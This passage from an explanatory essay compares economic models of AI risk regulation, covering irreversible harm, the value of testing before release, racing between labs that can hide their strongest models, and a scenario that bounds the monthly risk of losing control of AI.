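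Jones treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10 per cent of people. Many would consider the first much worse, because nobody would be left to recover, and he acknowledges that this could justify accepting less risk. He also leaves out the option of delaying AI while researchers make it safer.

### Why the models disagree

Fisher and Hanemann had already identified the assumption that divides Gans from Acemoglu and Lensman. Sometimes information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land, and sometimes only development produces it. For example, drilling off California is the only way to find out whether there is oil there, but biologists can study a forest's plants without felling it. Fisher and Hanemann thought research could usually reveal environmental harms, but said this had to be checked case by case. If only development provides the information,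 it also matters how much development is needed.

Gans's reversible case is close to Wildavsky's argument for trial and error, because people can learn from early use and correct their mistakes. Early use is much less valuable when the harm lasts and tests can provide the same information. If a technology were one of Bostrom's black balls, people would have no second period in which to use what they learned.

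Jones also disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman about growth. In his first model, faster growth makes a longer period of risk worthwhile, because society either uses AI or gives up the extra growth for good. In their model, society can wait and get most of the benefits later. A government that can delay AI without losing it should therefore be more cautious than Jones's model implies.

In the model in *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), people learn about a technology both by using it and as time passes. The regulator does not know how much a company has learned or how far its interests differ from the public's. The policy with the best guaranteed result limits how much the company can scale up the technology in each period, and the regulator adjusts that limit as evidence arrives. The proof does not establish how high the limit should be, who should set it, or how to enforce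 it.

### What the models leave out

None of the three main models includes competing developers. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose research could cause a disaster that permanently ends both their profits. When the danger is high enough, each firm wants to stop, but only if its rival stops too. Both stop by a definite point if each can see immediately when the other stops, but they may race until disaster strikes if they find out too slowly. A later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), finds that firms have more difficulty holding back when they can hide their strongest models, because a firm that stops holding back can build a larger lead before its rival notices. The gap between AI labs' internal and public models therefore makes voluntary restraint harder.

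A rival also limits how long a government can wait. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a leading lab that needs 18 months for development and can add a delay of up to 12 months. To keep the monthly risk of losing control of AI under a ceiling close to 1 per cent, safety research must halve the danger of the final model almost six times. The lab would need about 17 of the 30 months to do this if it devoted all its computing power to safety. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both the risk ceiling and the deadline. The scenario's figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

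The models also add up gains and losses regardless of who agreed to the risk. Acemoglu and Lensman include damage to people outside the firm, but the same amount of harm counts equally whether it falls on users or their neighbours. Jones notes that poor people might reasonably accept larger gambles than rich people, but nobody can opt out of an extinction risk that someone else creates.

When institutions are slow, a reversible harm can affect the decision much as a lasting one would. If the government in the worked example takes an extra period to withdraw a harmful technology, full release is worth 8, less than the 9 from conclusive tests, even though withdrawal would still end the harm. Such delays are common. American seat-belt laws, for example, were slow to arrive. Koh and Sanguanmoo show how to model the time that laws and protective technology take to develop, and this delay gives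 a regulator another reason to slow down.

Finally, in these models, harm is a fixed property of the technology that people gradually discover. But misuse changes as criminals learn. An early period with little misuse may mean only that they have not yet found a working method, so it is weaker evidence of safety than Acemoglu and Lensman's model assumes. A pilot with vetted users would also reveal little about what criminals might do. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that faster adoption can be best if regulation prevents misuse. Defenders learn too, so a model of AI hacking would have to include learning by both attackers and defenders.
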